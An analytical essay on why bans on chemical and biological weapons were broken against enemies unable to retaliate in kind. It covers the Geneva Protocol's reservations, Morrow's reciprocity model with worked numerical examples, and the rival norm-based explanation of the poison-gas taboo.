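# Weapons bans broken against enemies who could not retaliate in kind

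## The bans on gas and germ weapons and what they left open

Chemical weapons injure or kill by poisoning, and biological weapons by disease. Governments have outlawed both in a series of treaties that began in 1899. In the Second World War the great powers held large stocks of poison gas but did not use them against one another. Yet Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan used gas and germ weapons in China between 1937 and 1945, and Iraq used gas in the 1980s against Iran and against its own Kurdish population. In each case the attacker's enemies had few or no such weapons to use in return. One reading is that a weapons ban holds only between powers that can punish each other. The early treaties give that reading some support, because governments drafted them as bargains among the states that joined.

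### The Hague declaration and its collapse

Rules against poison in war are older than any of these treaties. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), a history based on the League of Nations archives, dates the first international accord against poison weapons to 1675, when France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed at Strasbourg to give up poisoned bullets. Zanders thinks formal accords became possible once opponents began to see each other as equals. Before that, a code might protect fellow believers but not infidels. Well into the nineteenth century, settlers used poison to exterminate the peoples whose land they were taking.

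The first Hague Peace Conference, in 1899, produced two separate rules. Delegates adopted a ban on poison and poisoned weapons in land war without discussion, but argued at length over asphyxiating gas, which no army had yet used. The parties to the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross, renounced only projectiles whose sole object was to spread such gases. The declaration applied only in wars between parties, and it lapsed as soon as a non-party joined one of the sides. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate argued that gas was untested, might prove decisive in a future war and need not cause superfluous suffering. Britain also stayed out at first, because there was no consensus.

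In April 1915 German troops released chlorine against French and Algerian soldiers at Ypres, in Belgium. Germany held that the declaration did not cover the attack, which used no projectiles. *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order* (Caves and Carus 2022) describes what followed as large-scale use by belligerents on both sides. The Allies' ability to retaliate with gas, once they had it, did not restore the ban.

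### The bargain of 1925

After the war the victors forbade Germany to make or import poison gas, and in 1922 five naval powers signed a treaty at Washington renouncing its use. That treaty never came into force, because France objected to its clauses on submarines. The next attempt came at a League of Nations conference on the international arms trade, which opened in Geneva in May 1925. The American delegation proposed a ban on exporting gas for use in war.

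Delegates of smaller states quickly saw that under an export ban, a country with a large chemical industry could go on making gas for itself, while a country without one could no longer buy any and so could not retaliate in kind if attacked. General de Marinis, who spoke for Italy, warned that an export ban without a ban on use would give the gas-producing powers a disproportionate advantage over everyone else. Ten years later Italy had that advantage over Ethiopia. According to *The CWC in the Context of the 1925 Geneva Debates* (Zanders, 1996), which compares the conference with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the Hungarian delegate proposed another remedy, which was to publish every discovery about defence against gas and make it available to all countries, civilians included, because nobody would keep using a weapon against which the enemy could protect himself. France objected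 that this would amount to admitting that gas warfare might happen, and Hungary withdrew the proposal.

The one-sided gas warfare that people feared was already happening in Morocco, where Spain, with German help, was using chemical bombs against a tribal uprising. Neither Britain nor France intervened, since both had a stake in the outcome.

The delegates gave up on controlling trade in these weapons and decided to ban their use instead. On 17 June 1925 they opened for signature the Geneva Protocol, a one-page agreement that prohibits the use in war of poisonous gases and, at Poland's insistence, of "bacteriological methods of warfare". It does not limit the development, production or stockpiling of either kind of weapon, and it provides no way to check compliance.

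In the Protocol's central phrase, the parties "agree to be bound as between themselves". Zanders reads this as making the Protocol a contract, in which each state made its pledge only to the other parties, not a promise that applied against any enemy. If one party breaks the contract by using gas, its victim may lawfully respond with gas. The Protocol does not protect a state that has not joined or, on this reading, a colony or an insurgent force, since neither could become a party.

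Many governments stated this explicitly when they joined. France set the pattern in 1926 with a two-part reservation. The Protocol would bind France only towards other parties, and it would cease to bind France towards any enemy whose armed forces, or whose allies' armed forces, failed to respect it. Britain and the Soviet Union attached the same two conditions. A government with both reservations therefore kept the right to retaliate in kind and to use gas first against a non-party. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, concludes in its entry on the Protocol that the reservations and the contractual form together turned it into a no-first-use agreement. Such an agreement offers most to states that own gas, because a state without any cannot use the right to retaliate in kind.

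The United States signed the Protocol in 1925, but its Senate did not approve it until 1974. Its wartime policy was much the same anyway. The U.S. Department of State's official history, *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*, quotes President Roosevelt's declaration of June 1943. Roosevelt said that the opinion of civilized mankind had outlawed such weapons, and promised that the country would not resort to them "unless they are first used by our enemies". His statement appeals to both a shared moral judgement and the threat of retaliation, which is one reason historians can cite the same restraint in support of rival explanations.

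### Which of the six states had joined

The three cases of use involve six states with different legal positions. The dates below, except China's, follow the State Department's list. Its compilers worked from the instruments in the archives of France, which keeps the ratifications as the treaty's depositary. For China, the list shows only the later declaration of the People's Republic.

| State | Became a party | Reservations | Position in the war |
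|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 April 1928 | None | Party, fighting a party |
| Ethiopia | 7 October 1935 | None | Party before the main gas attacks |
| Japan | 21 May 1970 | Not applicable in 1937–45 | Signatory only |
| China | August 1929 | None | Party, fighting a non-party |
| Iraq | 8 September 1931 | Both | Party, fighting a party |
| Iran | 5 November 1929 | None | Party, fighting a party |

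Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and the records disagree on whether Ethiopia had joined the Protocol by then. The State Department's list and the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the Protocol both give 7 October. A second American list under the same title, which also codes each state's reservations, gives 18 September, and the Swiss official record, *Protocole concernant la prohibition d'emploi à la guerre de gaz asphyxiants, toxiques*, gives 20 September. The Protocol's procedure may explain part of the disagreement. A state that signed in 1925 became a party when it deposited its ratification, but accession by a state that had not signed took effect only when France notified the other members, which could take months. Iran, for example, acceded in July 1929, and the Protocol entered into force for it in November. Ethiopia had signed in 1925, yet the Dutch record lists its later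 act as an accession, while the Swiss record lists it as a ratification.

The discrepancy does not matter for the question of gas, because Italy's sustained gas attacks began in December 1935, after every one of these dates. Masterson (2021) writes in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, a paper for the Arms Control Association, that Ethiopia was still outside the Protocol when Italy used gas, but the treaty records contradict this. Italy offered legal excuses for using gas, but it could not validly claim that Ethiopia was outside the Protocol.

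China's status causes a similar confusion. Caves and Carus date its accession to 1952, when the People's Republic declared that it had succeeded to the treaty, but the earlier Chinese government had joined in August 1929. Hansard's *Gas Warfare (Geneva Protocol)*, the list that the foreign secretary Anthony Eden gave the British parliament in June 1937, includes China among the states that had acceded and Japan among those that had signed but not ratified. Full-scale war between the two countries began the following month.

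The Protocol bound both sides in the wars between Italy and Ethiopia and between Iraq and Iran (joint ratification), but Italy and Iraq used gas anyway. Japan had not ratified the Protocol, so it was not bound. Zanders's statement that no party has ever broken the Protocol's ban on germ warfare is correct only because Japan was not a party. The Protocol was a contract between states, so the Kurds whom Iraq attacked, an ethnic minority within a member state, had no standing under it.

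### From banning use to banning possession

The two later conventions closed most of these openings by banning the weapons themselves. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons and toxins. Its title does not mention use, and the express ban on use remained in the Protocol. But a government that may not own germ weapons can hardly reserve a right to retaliate with them, and states began to withdraw their reservations. Britain gave up its right to retaliate with biological weapons in 1991. France withdrew its reservations altogether in 1996, as did Russia in 2001.

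Negotiations on chemical weapons took longer. Iraq's attacks made them more urgent, and in January 1989 representatives of 149 states met in Paris to restore the Protocol's authority. According to Zanders, the understanding that the Protocol's ban also applied inside a country's borders dates from that meeting. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Its parties may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy their existing stocks under the supervision of an international inspectorate. Masterson counted 193 parties in 2021. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not parties.

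The 1993 convention also abandoned the contract model. Each party renounces chemical weapons in all circumstances, even in retaliation, and is bound whether or not its enemy has joined. Zanders pointed out in 1996 that this can leave a law-abiding state in an acute dilemma, since it must find some other response to a gas attack. The convention allows every party to equip itself with the best available protection, and a party under attack or threat may ask the others for help, similar to a proposal that Hungary had withdrawn in 1925. The law therefore no longer relies on the threat of retaliation in kind to uphold the ban on gas. Violators have to be deterred in some other way, and enforcement has been patchy.

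### Two claims about retaliation

*Retaliation in kind* means answering a prohibited weapon with the same class of weapon, gas with gas or germs with germs. *Punishment by other means* covers any other harm or penalty that the victim or an outsider might impose, such as heavier conventional bombing, sanctions, intervention or trials. A state that has no gas may still be able to hurt its attacker badly in these ways. *Asymmetric use* is the use of a prohibited weapon against an enemy who cannot retaliate in kind. Such an enemy usually also lacks masks, protective clothing and medical care. This *protection gap* makes the evidence harder to interpret, because gas does more damage to people without masks and an attacker might choose it for that reason alone.

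The suspicion that bans hold only between equals contains two claims. The first is that an enemy's ability to retaliate in kind is necessary for restraint, so a state that owns a banned weapon and expects to gain by using it will hold back only if its enemy could answer with the same weapon. The second is that the lack of that ability is sufficient for violation, so any state that has the weapon will use it whenever its enemy cannot answer in kind.

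These two claims differ because restraint means more than non-use. A general who does not use gas because it would achieve nothing is not showing restraint. If a strong state fought an enemy that had no gas, and did not use its own because it saw no military value in it, that war would count against the sufficiency claim but not the necessity claim. If the same state had wanted the advantage, had no reply in kind to fear and had still refrained, both claims would fail. The second kind of case is much harder to establish because it depends on what leaders believed they would gain.

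The wars in Ethiopia and China, and Iraq's wars, are consistent with both claims but cannot prove either. Each involved a violation, and a list of violations leaves out any strong state that held back. The First World War disproves a third, separate claim, that the power to retaliate guarantees restraint, since both sides came to have gas and kept using it.

Few scholars of war would expect either claim to hold without exception. A weaker claim is that an enemy's inability to retaliate in kind makes a country more likely to break a ban. One contrary case cannot refute this, and testing it requires comparing many wars, including those in which nobody used the weapon.

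## The view that restraint rests on fear of retaliation

According to the reciprocity account, states keep weapons bans because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind. No court or police force can make countries at war obey a treaty. But each side can make the war worse for the other, and if both would rather fight without gas than with gas on both sides, neither has much to gain by using it first. The ban can then last even between governments that hate each other and have no particular scruples about gas.

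James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, develops this account in detail in *Order within Anarchy* (2014), his book on the laws of war. He counts the chemical weapons treaties among those that states have generally followed, and part of the reason may be how armies control the weapon. In the chapter *Assessing Variation across Issues*, he points out that soldiers can use gas only when their commanders supply it, whereas any soldier can shoot a prisoner. The victim of a gas attack can therefore be fairly sure that the enemy's leadership ordered it. When prisoners are killed, a government often cannot tell whether the enemy's leaders ordered the killing or soldiers acted on their own, a difficulty Morrow calls noise. A harsh reply may start a spiral of reprisals that neither side wanted, while doing nothing may invite more killing. Gas attacks create relatively little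 of this noise, so the threat of a reply in kind should enforce the ban on gas better than it enforces most other prohibitions.

### Morrow's model

Morrow set out the theory in draft chapters for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*, a seminar series at New York University. He starts from the game-theory concept of an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which each side's conduct is its best reply to the other's. Many situations allow more than one equilibrium, so each side also has to know which one they are following. For example, a war in which neither side uses gas and a war in which both do can each be an equilibrium.

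Morrow calls governments' shared understanding of how each will act a "common conjecture", and he regards treaty law as a written version of it. A treaty sets out what is banned and what will follow a violation. Ratifying it is a public signal that a government accepts those terms, and the signal is informative because a government that plans to break the rules has a reason not to ratify. But the shared understanding will fail in practice if a government would do better by breaking the treaty, even after the enemy's reply.

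Morrow (2009) gives the mathematics in a companion chapter, *Modeling Minutia*, which treats a war as a series of battles, each of which moves its winner one step closer to total victory. Before each battle, a side can give up or fight on, and if it fights on, it decides whether to break the ban. Breaking it improves the side's chance of winning the battle and hurts the enemy, but also has some drawback for the violator. A side breaks the ban when the added chance of winning, multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing that battle, outweighs the drawback. Since each additional violation has the same benefit and the same drawback, a side either keeps the ban completely or breaks it as much as it can.

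If neither side gains from gas, neither uses it and they need no agreement. If each would gain by using it alone, but both are worse off when both use it, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the threat of retaliation in the next battle can keep both to the ban. The agreement fails if only one side gains from gas. The other side might threaten to retaliate, but carrying out the threat would leave it worse off, so the attacker has no reason to believe it. A state with no gas is an extreme example, because it could not carry out the threat.

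The law professor Eric Posner notes in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* that a rule which puts one side at a disadvantage gives that side a reason to break it even if the enemy breaks it too. A ban enforced by retaliation therefore has to suit both sides reasonably well, both when they sign it and afterwards.

Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat is weakest against a side that is one battle away from winning the war, since after a victory nobody will be left to reply. With simplified letters, Morrow's condition for such a side to keep the ban is:

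(1 − q)(H − W) ≥ r(1 − W) − k

Here q is the side's chance of winning the battle while both sides keep the ban, and r is the extra chance it would get by breaking it. Victory in the war has a value of 1. If the side loses the battle, its position is worth H if both sides still keep the ban and W if both now break it. The loss the violator suffers from its own violation is k. The left side of the formula is the chance of having to face the reply times the damage the reply would do. The right side is the net gain from breaking the ban.

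Suppose, for illustration, that H is 0.6, W is 0.3, r is 0.2 and k is 0.02. The gain from breaking the ban is then 0.12. A side with an even chance of winning the battle expects to lose 0.15 from retaliation, so it keeps the ban. A side with a 70 per cent chance expects to lose only 0.09, so it breaks the ban. (In the full model, H and W would also change.) Morrow concludes that the stronger side is more likely to break such an agreement, other things being equal. The stronger side has less to fear from retaliation even when both sides own the same weapons.

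The model also predicts that a side that gains from gas will use it from the start of the war, since it has no reason to wait. If both sides hold back at first and one breaks the ban later, the model predicts that it is more likely to be the side that is winning. This contradicts the common idea that states turn to forbidden weapons in desperation. Iraq fits this prediction poorly, because the IILJ draft itself describes Iraq as using gas to make up for its weakening position against Iran.

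### A worked example

A simpler game shows more directly what changes when the victim cannot retaliate. The game and its numbers are illustrative, and its letters are unrelated to Morrow's.

A government can use gas now for a one-off gain, g. If the enemy is able to reply in kind, it will do so in every later period of the war, and each period of replies costs the attacker c. The government gives the next period a weight of d compared with the present one. A loss of c in every later period is then worth c·d + c·d² + c·d³ and so on, which adds up to c·d/(1 − d). Let p be the chance that the enemy can reply in kind. Finally, let a be what the breach costs the government in other ways. This includes its *audience cost*, the price it pays at home or abroad for breaking a public commitment, and any *third-party enforcement*, meaning punishment by states or bodies other than the victim. The government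 does better by holding back when:

g ≤ p·c·d/(1 − d) + a

If g = 10, c = 4 and d = 0.8, retaliation that is certain to follow would cost the attacker 4 × 0.8/0.2 = 16, compared with a gain of 10. If a is zero, the ban survives as long as p is at least 10/16, or 0.625.

| Chance of a reply in kind (p) | Expected cost of the reply | Smallest a that preserves restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 |
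| 0.625 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

When p is zero, the size of the enemy's threatened reply no longer matters, and restraint depends only on a. Asymmetric cases are useful because they remove the fear of retaliation in kind and so show whether anything else was holding the attacker back.

The weight a government gives the future matters as much as the enemy's arsenal. A government that expects the war to end soon will give later periods less weight. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.5, a reply that is certain to come causes a total loss of only 4, and the government will use gas unless a is at least 6. This result matches, in a simple game, Morrow's point about the side that is close to winning.

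The example probably understates the danger to a weak victim. It counts the gain from gas only once, but an enemy without masks may suffer as badly from the tenth attack as from the first. If the attacker can gain 10 in every period, the total is 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50, and a would have to reach 50 to deter the attacker. The protection gap therefore raises the gain from gas in the same wars where the risk of retaliation is lowest.

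Two other factors can favour the victim. An ally may be able to retaliate on behalf of a victim that has no gas, as Roosevelt threatened to do for China in 1942, and p is then above zero. If the victim can punish the attacker by other means, that adds another term to the right side of the inequality.

Morrow also allows for something like *a*, suggesting that a breach of a universal treaty might trigger audience costs that strengthen enforcement. Adding these costs makes the theory more realistic but changes its character, because a government that fears its own voters or its allies is no longer responding to the enemy. If *a* can also include a leader's private disgust at gas, the inequality can fit any decision. For the reciprocity account to remain distinct, *a* has to stand for penalties that somebody else could impose, and *p* has to account for most of the restraint.

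### Reciprocity in the law

The law of war long followed the same logic. In his 2009 article *Reciprocity and the Law of War*, the law professor Sean Watts separates two elements of reciprocity. The obligational element limits the law to wars between parties with parallel legal commitments. The observational element lets a party suspend or end its observance when the other side breaches the law. The two halves of France's 1926 reservation to the Geneva Protocol match these elements almost exactly.

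Watts argues that treaties of the late twentieth century weakened the principle of reciprocity but that it still shapes how states interpret and apply the law. The official position is stricter. The Red Cross study of customary law, quoted in the *Belligerent Reprisals Series* from West Point's Lieber Institute, holds that the duty to respect humanitarian law "does not depend on reciprocity". The series also observes that warring parties increasingly justify their own violations by pointing to the enemy's.

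Legal texts are weak evidence about motives, though. The French reservation shows that France wanted to keep the right to retaliate, but not that fear of French retaliation kept Germany from using gas in 1940. Establishing that requires evidence of what the belligerents thought would happen to them.

### Britain, Germany and their allies, 1939–45

The war in Europe best supports the reciprocity account. Both sides had gas and the means to use it, and they fought for nearly six years with very little restraint in other respects, but neither waged gas warfare against the other. *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history of chemical and biological weapons by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), weighs the incentives against the constraints for several belligerents, including Britain under threat of invasion, the Soviet Union during the German advance and Germany during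 the Allied landings in Normandy. One might expect a government to use everything it had in such emergencies.

The most direct German testimony comes from General Hermann Ochsner, who had commanded the German army's chemical troops. In a history he wrote for the US Army in 1949, Ochsner explained that Germany had not used gas against the Normandy landings in June 1944 because the Allies had overwhelming air superiority by then, and starting gas warfare "might have had incalculable consequences for our homeland". In terms of the worked example, the gain from using gas on crowded beaches could have been large, but p was close to one and c was enormous. The Allied threat was effective partly because the Allies had gas, and partly because they could reach German cities more or less at will, while Germany had become less able to reach theirs.

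General Ochsner's account deserves some caution because he wrote it for the victors after the defeat, and the final decision had not been his. He also set aside "the moral and political aspects" in passing, so he did not claim that fear was the only consideration. Better evidence may never appear, because German agencies and companies began destroying their records on chemical weapons in the autumn of 1944 and gave some orders only orally. Still, Ochsner had no obvious reason to attribute the restraint to fear rather than honour, which would have flattered him more.

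British leaders considered breaking the ban more than once. In 1940, commanders prepared to use gas first if German troops landed in England, which would have breached the Protocol because Germany was a party to it. The plan suggests that Britain was prepared to accept retaliation when its survival was at stake, as the inequality predicts when g is large enough. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to examine the use of gas against German cities. They advised against it, partly because Germany might retaliate.

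American policy, which Roosevelt had announced in 1943, depended on the same threat. In the US Army's official history, *The Chemical Warfare Service*, Kleber and Birdsell (1966) describe the army's chemical service as insurance. They note the paradox that the United States faced gas warfare in the First World War, when it was unprepared, but not in the Second, when it was prepared. This fits the idea that preparation deters, but prepared armies also have masks and training, which reduce what an enemy can gain from gas. The same pattern would therefore appear if the Germans had thought gas was not worth the trouble.

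Kleber and Birdsell also report that American commanders in 1918 hesitated to use gas because they feared retaliatory fire, although the Germans were already using it freely. The Americans' caution achieved little. An enemy that is already using gas has less left to threaten, which helps to explain why retaliation did not restore the ban in that war.

An accident in Italy shows how nervous the arrangement made both sides. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the port of Bari and hit the *John Harvey*, an American ship secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen*, in the newsletter Trench Art, reports 628 casualties, including 83 military personnel killed by the escaping chemicals. The Allies had brought the bombs only to retaliate if Germany used gas first. They concealed the cause of the injuries because they feared Germany would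 think an Allied gas attack was imminent. A stockpile held for retaliation looks much like one held for attack, and a government that expects a gas attack may decide to use gas first.

### What the eastern front adds

Germany's treatment of Soviet soldiers makes it hard to believe that the Nazi government had general humanitarian scruples. Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, reports that about 4 per cent of captured soldiers from the western powers died in German camps, compared with more than three million Soviet prisoners, or 57 per cent. Morrow attributes the difference to the convention on prisoners. Germany and the western powers had both ratified it, which gave each side grounds to expect decent treatment from the other, but the Soviet Union had not.

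This explanation seems incomplete. Nazi leaders were fighting a war of racial conquest in the east, so Soviet ratification probably would not have saved most of those prisoners. The Soviet Union also held German prisoners and could have retaliated in kind, but this did not protect its own men. The ability to retaliate evidently did not guarantee restraint when the stronger party wanted its captives dead or did not care whether they survived.

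Germany did not wage gas warfare against the Soviet army. Both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol, and both had gas. If Germany had chosen which rules to keep according to its respect for the enemy, the Soviet army should have been an early target. Fear of Soviet or British retaliation explains Germany's restraint better, although doubts about the value of gas in a war of movement would explain it too.

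The same state murdered Jews and other people with poison gas in its camps. The victims had no way to retaliate against Germany, with gas or by any other means. This was genocide, not a way of winning battles, and the perpetrators also killed vast numbers of people by shooting and starvation, so fear of retaliation cannot explain why the murders happened. But the murders show that the Nazi leadership had no general objection to killing with gas. Whatever kept it from using gas at Normandy must have been specific to that situation.

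### Specific, diffuse and strategic reciprocity

Some scholars use the word reciprocity to cover much more than what the enemy can do in return, which makes the account harder to refute and possibly empty.

In the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (November 2025), Bryan Peeler, a political scientist at the University of Manitoba, uses the international relations scholar Robert Keohane's distinction between specific and diffuse reciprocity. *Specific reciprocity* is a direct exchange in which one side complies because the other does. *Diffuse reciprocity* is the expectation that cooperative behaviour will bring a return over time, which may come from allies or the international community as well as from the enemy. A government that treats prisoners well to earn a reputation as a lawful state is practising the diffuse kind.

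Peeler's *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* divides specific reciprocity further. *Legal reciprocity* consists of conditions that states write into a treaty. *Strategic reciprocity* is a policy that a state can adopt, whatever the treaty provides, to induce the enemy to behave better. The state may match a violation, or it may offer protection first in the hope that the enemy will follow.

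In the book, Peeler uses this idea to predict how the United States will treat captured insurgents. It will grant them prisoner-of-war status when their organisation can do serious harm in return, most obviously by mistreating a large number of American captives, and will be more willing to refuse when the organisation holds few Americans. Peeler finds this pattern in two wars against opponents who did not observe the Geneva Conventions. In Vietnam the United States gave the status to captured Viet Cong because it was worried about Americans in enemy hands. After the attacks of September 2001 it refused the status to Taliban and al-Qaeda detainees.

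The comparison is helpful because the more powerful state was the same in both wars, while the other side's ability to hurt it changed. But Peeler reports that the officials who refused the status after 2001 had, for most of their public lives, opposed giving it to fighters who broke the rules. They might have made the same decision even if al-Qaeda had held hundreds of Americans. With only two wars to compare, it is hard to tell whether the officials acted from conviction or from a judgment about what the enemy could do in return.

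Peeler's later essay, the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (January 2026), presents strategic reciprocity as a third main type alongside the specific and diffuse ones. It broadens the term to cover restraint that preserves a state's legitimacy, attracts allies or wins the cooperation of civilians. Peeler adds "reciprocal recognition", which means acknowledging an enemy as a moral and legal subject, and suggests that it can survive when the enemy does not behave well in return. Peeler promised a third essay on drone warfare, great-power competition and other new forms of conflict, but in May 2026 the Lieber Institute's author page, *Dr Bryan Peeler*, listed only the first two.

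These definitions are so wide that almost any outcome can count as reciprocity, so the theory cannot predict which will occur. If a state spares an enemy who could retaliate, that is specific reciprocity. If the enemy could not retaliate, the state's restraint can be explained by concern for its reputation or recognition of the enemy's humanity. Even the use of gas can be made to fit, since, according to the November essay, the worst violations often occur where one side denies reciprocity altogether.

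This objection defeats the broad version as an explanation of who uses gas against whom. It does less damage to Peeler's essays, which are mainly about why soldiers and governments keep talking about fairness when the law requires unconditional compliance. The different kinds of reciprocity can still be useful if each is tested separately. Specific reciprocity should weaken when the enemy cannot respond in kind. Diffuse reciprocity should weaken when a state can act in secret, or when the states whose opinion it values do not care about the victim. Strategic reciprocity should depend on some identifiable advantage, such as the safety of captured soldiers. A government that recognizes the enemy as a moral subject has a reason to hold back even if nobody will ever repay it, so such recognition belongs with the norm account, the view that states hold back because they regard the weapon as illegitimate.

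### What would count against the account

The strongest evidence against this view would be a strong state that wanted to use gas, had no reason to fear retaliation in kind, and still held back. The government must also have expected no serious penalty from anyone else, because otherwise fear of that penalty could explain its restraint.

Changes during a single war also test this view. If it is right, an attacker should reduce or stop its gas attacks once the victim acquires gas or a powerful ally credibly promises to retaliate on the victim's behalf. The view loses support if the attacks continue at the same rate, or if they stopped well before retaliation became possible. These comparisons are more informative than comparisons between wars, because the attacker's leaders, army and attitude to the victim stay roughly the same.

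If fear of retaliation explains restraint, the records of governments that held back from using gas should show officials discussing what the enemy would do in return. If the records instead show that generals thought gas useless, or that ministers refused to consider it, a rival explanation fits better, even if the enemy had gas.

The account also predicts that a treaty will give little protection to a state that cannot retaliate. If joint ratification restrained attackers just as well when the victim had no gas, fear of retaliation could not explain why the treaty worked. Morrow's own theory also allows for a treaty to protect such a state less well, since he thinks that retaliation works better when a treaty has made clear what counts as a breach. His statistics on twentieth-century wars are relevant to both points.

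A government that expects neither retaliation nor any other penalty has no need to hide what it is doing. If an attacker conceals its use of gas against a helpless enemy, or goes to some trouble to deny it, it probably expects some penalty if exposed, but one too small to prevent the attack.

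## The rival views that restraint rests on norms or on military usefulness

The threat of retaliation in kind may explain why governments left their gas in storage, but not why they feared a gas attack more than other attacks the enemy could make. In the Second World War both sides firebombed cities and sank merchant ships, although each knew that the other could do the same. The norm account, which the political scientists Price and Tannenwald give in *Norms and Deterrence*, is that people had already come to regard gas as illegitimate in a way that high explosive was not, and that this judgement gave the threat of retaliation much of its force. The simpler military-utility account is that gas is a poor weapon against a good army, so governments gave up little by not using it.

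### An accidental taboo

Richard Price tells the history behind the norm account in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) and the book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). A genealogy, an idea he borrows from the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault, traces a moral rule back through the accidents and power struggles that shaped it, without assuming that anyone designed the rule for its current purpose.

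One accident was the timing of the Hague declaration of 1899. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, an interview for an American history programme, Price calls the gas ban "almost a throwaway" because no government had gas weapons, so none lost anything by renouncing them. The declaration failed in 1915, but it was useful afterwards because diplomats could describe any new ban as restoring an old one.

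Another was a publicity campaign that backfired. After the First World War, chemical manufacturers in the United States and Britain wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid being closed in peacetime. Both spread alarming stories about what future gases would do. In March 1921 a *New York Times* headline, drawing on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, announced that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. Opponents of gas were saying much the same, so for some years nobody challenged the exaggerations. The campaign was meant to win support for gas warfare preparations, but it led to new efforts to ban gas warfare. By December 1926 the president of the American Chemical Society was complaining that the feeling against gas came from hysteria and propaganda.

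At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding it only against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed for a complete ban on first use, though he would have settled for less if other delegations had resisted. The other delegations accepted the ban because they thought it repeated earlier ones, including the one imposed on Germany, and would not stop anyone preparing for gas warfare. At Geneva in 1925, the arms trade conference decided that it had no authority to create a new rule against gas, so the delegates presented the Protocol as confirming an existing one. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed on any ban between the wars without the declaration of 1899.

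This history explains how governments came to write the bans, but a written ban had restrained nobody in 1915, so the norm account also needs evidence that the stigma changed what armies did. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, points out that most new weapons have faults, and that armies usually keep improving them until they find situations where the weapons are worth using. He thinks the stigma interrupted this process for gas, so that armies entered the Second World War badly prepared to use it. Some evidence for this comes from Germany. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* cites a post-war study for the US Army's Chemical Corps to support the view that legal restraints were part of the reason gas had low priority in German allocations.

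The fact that armies had fought a world war without gas strengthened the taboo. At a US Senate hearing about Iraq in June 1990, somebody remarked that chemical weapons must be reprehensible, since even Hitler had not used them. Nobody present knew why Hitler had held back. If he did so because he feared Allied bombers, as General Ochsner's testimony suggests, a decision that had little to do with morality became an argument for the moral rule. Fear may therefore explain the restraint of 1944, while the norm explains some of the later restraint.

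Price and Tannenwald also find that the taboo has become harder to question. In 1915 Germany defended gas as no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. During the American debate over the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed objected that it would prevent the United States from using gas on "the next savage race" it fought and force it to use bayonets and machine guns instead. Neither Italy in the 1930s nor Iraq in the 1980s tried to defend gas as humane. Iraq denied using it until the last year of the war with Iran, and then pleaded self-defence while claiming to support the general ban. This is good evidence that Iraq recognised a rule, but much weaker evidence that the rule restrained it, because Iraq went on using gas.

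*The Poison Weapons Taboo* reports the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum's suggestion that the taboo has a genetic basis, because an inborn aversion to toxic substances would have helped people survive. Price rejects this, partly because soldiers of the First World War disagreed about whether gas was worse than other weapons. In Erich Maria Remarque's novel *All Quiet on the Western Front*, for example, the soldiers find tanks the most horrifying thing in the war. Mandelbaum's suggestion also has difficulty explaining why poison weapons were used against some enemies and not others, since an inborn disgust at poison should not depend on who the victim is.

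Price and Tannenwald call the norm a necessary condition for the general pattern of non-use, though they do not claim that it decides every case. They refuse to weigh it against other causes because, they argue, a shortage of shells or an officer's dislike of gas mattered politically only once people regarded gas as controversial. They may be right, but if shortages, dislike and fear are all partly due to the norm, it is difficult to imagine a wartime record that would show the norm had no effect. Price's claim that the norm protected some enemies better than others is easier to test.

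### Civilised and uncivilised enemies

The Hague declaration protected only its own parties, mostly states that saw themselves as a civilised society. Taking part in the regulation of war was one way to qualify as a member of that society. Price and Tannenwald argue that this made it difficult for advanced states to use gas on each other as an ordinary weapon, but also weakened the taboo in places these states regarded as uncivilised.

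Attackers used this language themselves. In July 1935, three months before the invasion of Ethiopia, a newspaper carried the Italian argument that the country was not worthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Given its date, the argument was a justification for the war as a whole and not specifically for gas. In July 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended the use of gas by saying, "You are living on a civilized continent." Such statements show what a government thought might excuse it abroad, but they are poor evidence of its motives, because a government that had chosen gas for purely military reasons would have wanted the same excuse.

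Armies also treated colonial wars as a separate matter. After Italy used gas in Ethiopia, the American military denied that there was anything to learn from its use against a totally unprepared enemy in a colonial war, and the Germans made a similar assessment. This fits the idea that Europeans saw colonial wars as different from wars among themselves. But the Americans' stated reason was partly that the Ethiopians were unprepared, which concerns their lack of gas masks as much as whether they were considered civilised.

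Price draws a sharper contrast between British reactions to Spain and to China. In August 1936, soon after the Spanish Civil War began, *The Times* reported that government forces had used tear gas. The insurgents announced that they had gas too but would not break international law by using it. Britain sent diplomats to investigate and to warn that using gas, even in reprisal, would have grave consequences. The outside world ignored reports of Japanese gas attacks in China. Britain's alarm about Spain fits the norm account, but Spain was also much closer to Britain, and gas there might have set a precedent for the wider European war that British ministers feared.

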